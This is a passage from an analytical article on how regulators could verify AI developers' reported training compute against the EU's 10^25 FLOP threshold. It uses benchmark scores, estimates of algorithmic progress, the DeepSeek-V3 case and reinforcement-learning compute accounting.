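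Prompts and settings matter for strong models too. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55 per cent, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI thinks the evaluation settings explain the difference, but developers often don't publish their settings. A ten-point difference on GPQA corresponds to an almost sevenfold difference in compute. A regulator should therefore run the tests itself, in the same way for every model, and not mix its results with published ones.

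Refusals lower scores on ordinary benchmarks, as they do on tests of obscure facts. Base models are also at a disadvantage because they have had little practice answering questions. Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first on a test of medical diagnosis, but were about as accurate as doctors after practising the task.

### Which false reports would stand out

If the developer of the example model had used far more compute than it reported, the model might score far above the curve. With an error factor of 5, ordinary error becomes an unlikely explanation only if the implied compute exceeds 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which on GPQA means a score more than 8 points above the expected one. Even then, contamination, practice or distillation could explain the score.

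An overstated figure is as hard to refute from benchmark scores as from any other measure of performance.

Benchmark scores reveal even a large understatement of training compute only if the developer used the compute well. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its June 2023 version scored 33 per cent on GPQA and 21 per cent on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's tests. Google's Gemma 2 27B, released a year later, scored 35 and 23 per cent with a tenth of the compute. A developer that used GPT-4's methods and compute in mid-2024 could therefore have reported a tenth of its actual compute, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and its scores on these tests would have given no reason to doubt the figure.

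## How much uncertainty does algorithmic progress add?

Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4's scores on two tests with a tenth of the compute, about 15 months after GPT-4's release. If better methods and data explain the whole reduction, the compute needed for those scores fell about sixfold a year. The rate of algorithmic progress, g, is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. An outsider checking a model needs to know g because the reference curve is usually based on older models.

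If the reference models are t years older, the implied compute comes out too high by a factor of g^t, so the correction is

corrected compute = implied compute / g^t

Suppose a score once took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and another developer's model reaches it 18 months later. Then t is 1.5, and the answer depends heavily on g:

| Yearly gain (g) | Gain over 18 months | Corrected compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
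| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 15 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 20 | 89 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 465 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The model's estimated training compute is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if we assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and well below it if we assume sixfold. The estimate equals the threshold at a rate of about 3.3-fold a year.

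The correction can also explain why a truthful report disagrees with a compute estimate. In the GPQA check in the previous section, the example model's score implied 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the reported figure. If the reference models were a year older on average, correcting for threefold annual progress would lower this to 7.6 × 10^24, close to the reported 7.2 × 10^24. However, a developer that had understated its compute threefold could offer the same explanation.

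### Estimates from loss and from benchmarks

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses the losses of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, measured on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. The paper fits these losses with a modified Chinchilla formula that replaces parameters and tokens with "effective" amounts. These amounts grow exponentially with the publication date, so a newer model reaches a lower loss with the same N and D. The fitted growth rates give the rate of progress.

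By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts g between 6.3 and 1.8. In the example above, that interval alone would allow a training compute of 3.8 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

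They also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in early 2026 by one of the same researchers, calls this assumption clearly false. It cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the growth rate could be up to nine times slower as a result. The earlier study is also out of date, and it left out post-training.

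Ho and colleagues used benchmarks instead of loss. In their formula from the previous section, capability = k × ln F + b, they kept k at its average for the Llama families and tracked b, the quality of methods and data, among the models that set new capability records, leaving out distilled ones. It rose by 0.297 a year, so

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of g depends heavily on k, which varies between model families. Using the value of k from the first Llama family alone gives a g of 5, while Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. When k is smaller, extra compute adds less capability, so more of the improvement must come from better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including the statistical error, their range for g is 1 to 50. When they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable,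 their central estimate rose to 9.

Other estimates vary just as much. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error bars. The article's own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

That interval is a factor of 5 either way for one year, so the error in the correction is a factor of 5^t when the reference models are t years old. It reaches 1.4, the largest error the example allows, at only two and a half months. It is a factor of 3 at eight months and 11 at 18 months.

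The rate of algorithmic progress may also have changed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models appeared. The index does not measure efficiency directly, but this acceleration is a reason to distrust a rate measured on data that end in 2023.

### Catch-up progress

The highest serious estimates are of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, measures it for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it lists the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model that did so, then fits a line to their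 compute over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

Algorithmic progress can be fast. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on the index with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons before answering and uses many more tokens, so some of the saving in training compute comes from using more test-time compute.

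Critics objected that the method was unstable, since its estimate was about twofold a year at one capability level and 30,000-fold at another. Each line is based on a handful of models and follows the lowest compute figures, so any figure that is wrongly low pulls the line down. Newer models are also more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks. One critic suspected that the result came from starting with Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for weaker methods with a lot of compute. The author removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic also agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

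The catch-up rate seems more relevant to checking a compute report than progress among the leading models, which its critics prefer to measure. A regulator's hard cases are mostly models near the threshold, which match the capabilities larger models had a year or two earlier. But the catch-up rate describes the most efficient model at each date, so it gives close to the least compute that could explain a score, and an ordinary developer would have needed more.

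### Differences between developers

Even an exact value of g would describe only the average, and developers differ widely at any one date. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated these differences from shared progress. They used 809 non-reasoning models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and calculated compute with the 6ND rule. They then split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, into the effects of its compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. Dividing each of the last three parts by the effect of compute converts it into a multiple of compute.

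Shared progress was 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. This is roughly 3.5-fold a year, in line with the older estimates. The differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek's models used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and Microsoft's used it 60 times as efficiently.

The largest problem for a check is the variation in efficiency that remains after accounting for the developer and the date. Among the main developers, models at the 90th percentile of this remaining variation used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Splitting that range evenly gives an error factor of about 6.4 in either direction, which would remain even if an outsider knew the average rate of algorithmic progress and the developer's usual efficiency exactly. On MATH Level 5, the range was 186-fold, which gives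 an error factor of nearly 14.

Some of this spread comes from how compute is counted. The most efficient model in one of Mertens and colleagues' comparisons is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, listed at about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia made it by pruning a larger model, and the figure appears to cover only the training after pruning. Microsoft's small models were trained largely on text generated by other models, which probably explains much of their lead. The compute figures for the largest closed models are guesses by outsiders, though the main results held without them. A regulator would still face most of the spread, because developers' reports have the same gaps.

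Developers may also improve at different times. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If so, a single yearly rate would have been too low for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025.

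### Gains that grow with scale

The correction g^t also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts needs 1.1 times less compute than a dense model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times less at 10^25 FLOP. In that case, an outsider who measured the saving on small models and applied it to a large one would overestimate the large model's compute by a factor of 3.6.

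A scaling law makes the reason clear. Suppose the loss above E falls as A/C^a with old methods and as B/C^b with new ones, where C is compute. To match a new model, the old methods need compute in proportion to C^(b/a), so

saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If b is 10 per cent larger than a, the saving grows by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. In that case, a correction measured at 10^19 FLOP would be too small by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

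In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by training small transformers alongside LSTMs, which dominated language modelling before 2017 and read text one token at a time while updating a running memory. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which took larger models. By contrast, removing four later improvements from the transformer barely changed how its loss fell with compute.

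They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, dividing compute between parameters and tokens as the Chinchilla study recommends cuts it by a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted cuts it by a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, well below the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* gets by extending its estimated rate of progress over nine years. In very small models, the combined gain is less than 100-fold.

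The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which Epoch AI notes used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. An earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure. The experiments also left out data quality and post-training, which may account for most recent progress. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to explain by differences in design alone.

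The finding that the rate of progress depends on the starting point is less sensitive to the exact numbers. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series becomes 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to dense transformers, over which it has a constant twofold efficiency advantage. No outsider today would build a reference curve from LSTMs, so a historical rate that includes the switch to transformers shouldn't be applied to a curve built from recent models.

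Recent models also show a hint of scale dependence. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the smaller and larger halves of 122 models from major developers. Their coefficients convert to a shared gain of 1.7-fold for the smaller half and about 50-fold for the larger. Both figures are very uncertain because each half has only 61 models, and the gain for the smaller half is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Still, the pooled figure of 7.5-fold may describe neither group well.

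### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known dispute over a low compute figure began in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months before DeepSeek's model. That is more than eleven times the compute DeepSeek reported, yet in DeepSeek's tests its model scored 59 per cent on GPQA Diamond and Meta's scored 51. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a check calibrated on the Llama model would have implied that DeepSeek used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Correcting for five months of algorithmic progress at a sixfold yearly rate lowers this only to 8.4 × 10^25, which is 25 times the reported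 figure. Even if the two models had scored the same, g would have to be about 350 for the five-month gap to explain the difference in compute.

Many people doubted DeepSeek, but often for reasons that had little to do with compute. Much of the argument was about money. DeepSeek priced the run at about $5.6 million, which covered rented chip time for the final training but excluded earlier research and experiments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips, which American export controls barred it from buying. That would have been a serious matter for export controls but little help in checking the compute for one training run, since 50,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could have done all the reported arithmetic in two days.

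DeepSeek's reported figures are consistent with each other. It reported 2.66 million H800 hours for pretraining, which allow 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 operations a second per chip. The 6ND figure is 34 per cent of that, a typical utilization rate. To have crossed 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported, and correspondingly more chip time. Anyone can count the model's parameters, but the chip hours and token count are DeepSeek's own figures.

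DeepSeek saved time and money by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and overlapping it with communication between chips. Neither technique reduced the number of operations, so they don't explain the low FLOP count. Part of the difference from Llama 3.1 405B, which is a dense model, comes from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, for which Gundlach and colleagues take a factor of 2 from the literature. That leaves a factor of almost 6 at equal scores, which presumably came from the data, other changes in training, and post-training that included distillation from DeepSeek's own reasoning model.

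The choice of comparison matters as much. DeepSeek-V3's reported compute looks almost impossible next to Llama's but only slightly surprising next to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In January 2025 Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly on trend. He took costs to be falling fourfold a year and DeepSeek-V3 to be weaker than the leading American models by about a factor of 2 in compute, so he thought it would be normal for it to cost an eighth as much as American models a year older. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is 11 times DeepSeek's figure, somewhat more than that factor of eight.

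Correcting for the developer wouldn't have resolved the uncertainty either. Across all the models Mertens and colleagues studied, Meta's got about twice as much from their compute as DeepSeek's. But among the larger models from major developers, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek's got about seven times as much as Meta's.

### Recalibrating on recent open models

If a regulator refits the reference curve every few months to newly released open models, t stays small and the value of g hardly matters. But the differences between individual models remain. The table combines them with the uncertainty in the yearly rate, using Epoch AI's guess of 2 to 50 for the rate and the 41-fold range for the models. Both are 80 per cent intervals, and the calculation treats them as independent.

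| Age of the reference models | Error factor from the rate | Combined error factor | Range around 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 6.4 | 1.1 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 7.6 | 9.5 × 10^23 to 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 18 months | 11 | 21 | 3.4 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^26 |

Recalibration is therefore well worth doing, but most of its benefit comes from replacing very old models. Using several benchmarks and choosing similar models should reduce the error further, given that no estimate in Epoch AI's seven tests was off by more than a factor of 5.

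A curve fitted to open models doesn't bound the error in a compute estimate for a closed model. The curve uses open models because their parameters can be counted and their token counts are sometimes published. It therefore reflects how efficient open developers are, and a company with better private data could be far more efficient.

If a recent open model reached a score with a certain amount of compute, another developer's claim to have done the same is at least possible. For models near the European threshold, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are useful comparisons, at 3.3 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If the example model scored no better than DeepSeek-V3, its score would give no reason to doubt the reported 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twice what DeepSeek says it needed. The developer might still have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP less efficiently to reach the same score.

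A regulator could get a more suitable correction from the developer. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their yearly gains by using the scaling curve of last year's methods to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model's performance. If last year's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP and the new model took 3 × 10^25, the gain is a factor of about 3.3. This measures one developer's progress at the new model's scale, so it avoids both the industry average and the extrapolation from small models. But the calculation uses the new model's training compute as an input, so a developer that understated the compute would overstate the gain by the same factor. The regulator could avoid this by retraining smaller models with both sets of methods and measuring the gain itself.

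## What changes when a model is trained by reinforcement learning and reasons at length?

The checks so far mostly treat training as one long pass over text, which was a fair description when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining then used 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have added a growing stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. This stage's compute can't be inferred from the parameter count or the base model's loss.

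### Counting the attempts

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the updated model tries the next problems.

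*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. Some chips, the generators, only write attempts, while others, the trainers, update the parameters. Each update uses 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

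The rule of six assumes that the text already exists. Here the model has to write it first, at 2 operations per parameter per token, before training on it at the usual 6. If G is the number of tokens the model generates and T the number it trains on, then

reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 2 × N × G + 6 × N × T

If the developer trains on every attempt, the number of tokens generated (G) equals the number trained on (T), and training takes 8 operations per parameter per token. If half the tokens come from problems that provide no training signal and the developer drops them, training takes 5 operations per parameter for each token generated, or 10 for each token trained on.

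Take the example model, with 100 billion parameters and a reported 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and suppose that its attempts average 10,000 tokens. One update with 768 attempts involves 7.7 million tokens:

generating: 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (7.7 × 10^6) ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

updating: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (7.7 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP

Ten thousand such updates would take 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the reported total. The model is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP below the European threshold, and the developer would need about 46 times as much reinforcement learning, or 350 million attempts, to reach it.

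The choice of formula can determine whether the model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose the developer generated 5.6 trillion tokens and trained on half of them. Counting both generation and training gives 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the model's total to exactly 10^25. A developer who applied 6ND to only the 2.8 trillion tokens used for training would get 1.7 × 10^24 and would report a total of 8.9 × 10^24 in good faith.

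When no program can check an answer, a second model, called a reward model, may be needed to score it. If it is as large as the model being trained and processes each attempt once, it adds another 2 operations per parameter per token, plus the compute used to train it. Epoch AI criticises regulatory compute counts for leaving out reward models. Attention also takes more compute when attempts are long. By the formula from the first section, it adds about 8 per cent to the example's compute for attempts of 10,000 tokens and about 83 per cent for attempts of 100,000.

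Chip time is an imperfect substitute for this count because generating text tends to leave chips idle while they fetch data from memory. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore usually contains fewer operations than an hour of pretraining. The reasoning stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 10^23 FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. That is about 20 per cent of the chips' peak speed. An outsider who assumed the 40 per cent common in pretraining would have overestimated the compute by a factor of two.

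### Equal loss, different scores

The post that Anthropic published with its loss curve on 4 December 2026 gives the clearest evidence that scores no longer track pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the models that the post compares. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores and intervals for the same models.

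| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | all three nearly the same | 130 | 130.0 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
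| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. In Epoch AI's version, the intervals for these pairs don't overlap, so the gaps are unlikely to be noise. The differences between the Claude models are less certain because the intervals for 3.6 and 3.7 overlap slightly.

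The equal losses would make sense if OpenAI built all three models on one base. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that these models and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's loss curve similarly, except for GPT-4.5. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

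A benchmark check would have put o1's training compute at about 50 times GPT-4o's, because o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capabilities index and a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 9 points. But Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training added less than a tenth to GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The same conversion gives o3 about 250 times GPT-4o's compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 12 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

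GPT-4.5 fits the old relation between training compute and capability. It used about ten times the pretraining compute of its predecessor, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and scores about 11 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Better methods probably account for some of the gain, but a curve fitted to ordinary models would have given a sensible estimate of its compute.

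The loss check, by contrast, would have shown nothing unusual about o1 or o3. Letting the models reason first wouldn't have changed the result because, according to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's post, reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss.

### How large the runs have become

For most models, nobody outside the company knows the size of the reinforcement-learning run, and public estimates can differ widely. DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers about R1-Zero, which it made from the DeepSeek-V3 base model, yet Khatri and colleagues put the model's reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute and Epoch AI put it at 20 per cent.

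The lower figure, 3.75 per cent, appears to be a ratio of chip time, 100,000 H800-hours against the 2.66 million that DeepSeek reported for pretraining. Epoch AI's figure looks too high for those hours. A fifth of V3's pretraining is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while 100,000 H800-hours allow only 3.6 × 10^23 at the chip's full 16-bit speed. Calculating with 8-bit numbers could double that speed, but the chips would still have had to run at over 90 per cent of the new maximum. The lower figure may also overstate the share of operations, if the chips were less busy than in pretraining.

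Reinforcement-learning runs have grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining.

Growth like that can't last long. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* considers what would happen if jumps like the one from o1 to o3 continued. According to The Decoder, typical reasoning training stages at the time took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest complete training runs, such as Grok 3's, took over 10^26. Two or three tenfold jumps would close that gap, which would take 6 to 15 months at Epoch AI's rate. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the developers'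 total supply of chips.

The coding company Cursor has since reported that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied. Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained base. Digital Applied also claims that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the leading laboratories generally. That seems premature, since one coding model built on an existing base isn't much evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their compute.

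The example model would cross the threshold if its reinforcement learning used 39 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. If the ratio were the same as o1's, the model's total would be at most 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. With Composer 1.5's ratio, the total would be more than 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider would count the same 100 billion parameters and measure the same base loss in both cases.

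### Scores that level off

Pretraining loss can be turned back into compute, at least roughly, because it follows a known curve. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar curve in reinforcement learning, in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held back from training. It followed an S-shape:

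R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

An outsider would want to solve this for C:

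C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

The term A − R causes the problem because it approaches zero as the score nears its ceiling. The best recipe tested had a ceiling of 0.61, and three repeats of a run suggested a margin of ±0.02. The table shows the effect of that margin, with R₀ = 0.20 and B = 2 chosen for illustration. Its entries are multiples of C_mid.

| Measured pass rate | Ceiling 0.59 | Ceiling 0.61 | Ceiling 0.63 |
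|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.55 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.58 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.59 | no finite answer | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The estimate is quite good in the middle of the curve, and better than any the loss check can give for long pretraining runs. Near the top it fails, as the loss check does when the data term is close to zero. A developer that kept training after the gains had stopped could use several times the compute with almost no effect on the score.

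This assumes the training recipe is known. Different recipes have different ceilings, and small technical choices can move them. Computing the model's last step at higher precision raised one early recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A pass rate of 0.50 implies compute of 3.9 times C_mid with the lower ceiling, compared with 1.7 times with the higher one, and C_mid can also differ between recipes. The compute needed to reach a given performance also depends on the base model. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture of experts, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute.

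Papers also disagree somewhat about the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late, at more compute than most compute-limited runs reach. Before then, a simpler law, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, fits about as well. Extrapolating either law to as much as twice the compute was highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, steady gains that follow the simpler law for a model with 35 billion active parameters. An outsider who sees only a final score can't tell whether the model was still improving steadily or had reached the plateau.

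Both laws help a developer forecast its own run. They use problems like those in the training set, and Khatri and colleagues measure compute in chip-hours, so a recipe that keeps chips busier counts as more efficient even if the operations per attempt stay the same. Checking someone else's model would require something like a law that combines pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement-learning data, which Khatri and colleagues name as future work.

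### One model, many scores

A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it reasons. Generating an answer takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, and this test-time compute is not part of training compute. The same weights can therefore produce a range of scores, and each score would give a different estimate of training compute.

OpenAI published the best-known curves of accuracy against compute with o1. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 80 per cent as test-time compute increased 100-fold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. A companion chart, also with a logarithmic compute scale, showed accuracy rising about half as steeply with compute used for reinforcement learning.

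Those two slopes let us convert between reasoning length and reinforcement-learning compute. If reasoning ten times as long adds 30 points, and ten times as much reinforcement learning adds 15, then a tenfold increase in reasoning raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Tripling the length of the answers would raise it as much as about nine times the reinforcement learning. These figures come from one model on one exam, in the steep middle of the curve. Near either end, longer reasoning would add fewer points.

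It is harder to isolate how much pretraining compute the reinforcement learning is worth, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in both how it was trained and how it answers. Epoch AI gives scores of 48 per cent for GPT-4o and 77 for o1 at its high setting on GPQA Diamond, and 50 and 95 on MATH Level 5. At the slopes used earlier for ordinary models, 12 and 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching those gains by pretraining alone would have taken about 260 and 440 times the compute. The capabilities index gave a multiple of 50. These figures are unmeasured, since no one has trained a model of that size to check them, but all three are much larger than the sixfold or tenfold yearly gains discussed in the previous section.

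Epoch AI's data suggest that most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain from reasoning comes from its longer answers. With reasoning on, the model's score rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, and the ordinary model it was probably derived from falls only slightly below the same line. But a developer can train a model on its own successful long answers until it needs fewer tokens to reach them, so that some of the gain from test-time compute comes from training instead.

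Reasoning also complicates the correction for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* classes o1's jump as a major algorithmic innovation, since it took little extra training compute. A yearly rate measured on benchmark scores from 2024 onwards therefore already includes some of the effect of reasoning, and an outsider who applied that rate and then added a separate allowance for reasoning would count that part twice. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning also explains why Anthropic's scores began rising faster about a year later than OpenAI's.

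### Which tests remove the effect?

Turning reasoning off is the easiest remedy where the developer offers the option. It makes a model more comparable to the ordinary models the reference curves are based on, but it doesn't undo the effects of reinforcement learning on the weights. Kimi K2 scores 140.4 on Epoch AI's index in its ordinary version and 145.1 in the version that reasons at length. Even the lower score is 12 points above GPT-4o's, although Moonshot reports less than a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. Long reasoning can't explain that gap, which presumably comes from better data and methods, including reinforcement learning. An evaluator using an API also has to trust that the setting really turns reasoning off, and even then the model may reason in its visible answer instead.

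Giving every reasoning model the same answer budget would at least make them comparable with each other. Published scores often aren't measured this way. Epoch AI's index lists Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000, and several OpenAI models at settings named only "high" or "xhigh". Even with equal token budgets, the amount of computation can differ, since a token from the example model takes three times as many operations as one from Kimi K2.

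Testing at a single budget can also favour one training method over another. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens in training instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. A regulator with the weights would do better to test at several budgets and compare the whole curves. With an API, the provider could run several attempts in parallel and return only the best, so the customer would see one short answer.

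Testing the base model avoids both problems, which is one advantage of the shared loss measure that Pachocki proposes. But the test covers only pretraining compute, which is the smaller part of the total for a model like Composer 1.5.

The size of the improvement from the base model to the final one is a poor guide to the compute used in post-training. R1-Zero went from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME in 8,000 updates, using less than 4 per cent of the chip time of pretraining. A run that used 20 times as much might have ended only a little higher, if the score was already near its ceiling. The improvement between base and final models also combines the effects of reinforcement learning with those of fine-tuning and distillation, which can raise scores with much less compute from the developer of the final model.

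With both sets of weights, an evaluator could measure how far the parameters moved. That distance would depend on the learning rate as well as the number of updates, which is also why quantization damage is a poor measure of training length. Some of the compute also doesn't change the parameters. When every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails, generating those attempts takes 2 operations per parameter per token, but they contribute nothing to the update. In the earlier case where the example developer generated 5.6 trillion tokens and trained on half, generating the unused half took 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

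None of the four remedies measures reinforcement-learning compute itself. A regulator who wants that number has to ask for records of how many tokens were generated, how many were used for training, which other models scored the attempts, and how many chip-hours the run took. The chip-hours are useful even without the other records. Multiplying them by the chips' peak speed, as with R1-Zero's 100,000, gives an upper limit on the number of operations, including those spent on attempts the developer discarded.

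## Can these checks police a compute threshold?

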